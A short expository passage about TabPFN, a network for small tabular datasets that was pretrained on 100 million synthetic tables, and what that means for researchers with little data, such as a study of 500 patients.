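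TabPFN does best on small tables, where kernel methods had seemed least likely to be displaced, but it was trained on a large amount of data. Its 100 million synthetic tables would contain 10 billion examples even if each had only 100 rows. A researcher with data on 500 patients can now use a network trained on far more data than any hospital has, though none of that training data came from real patients.
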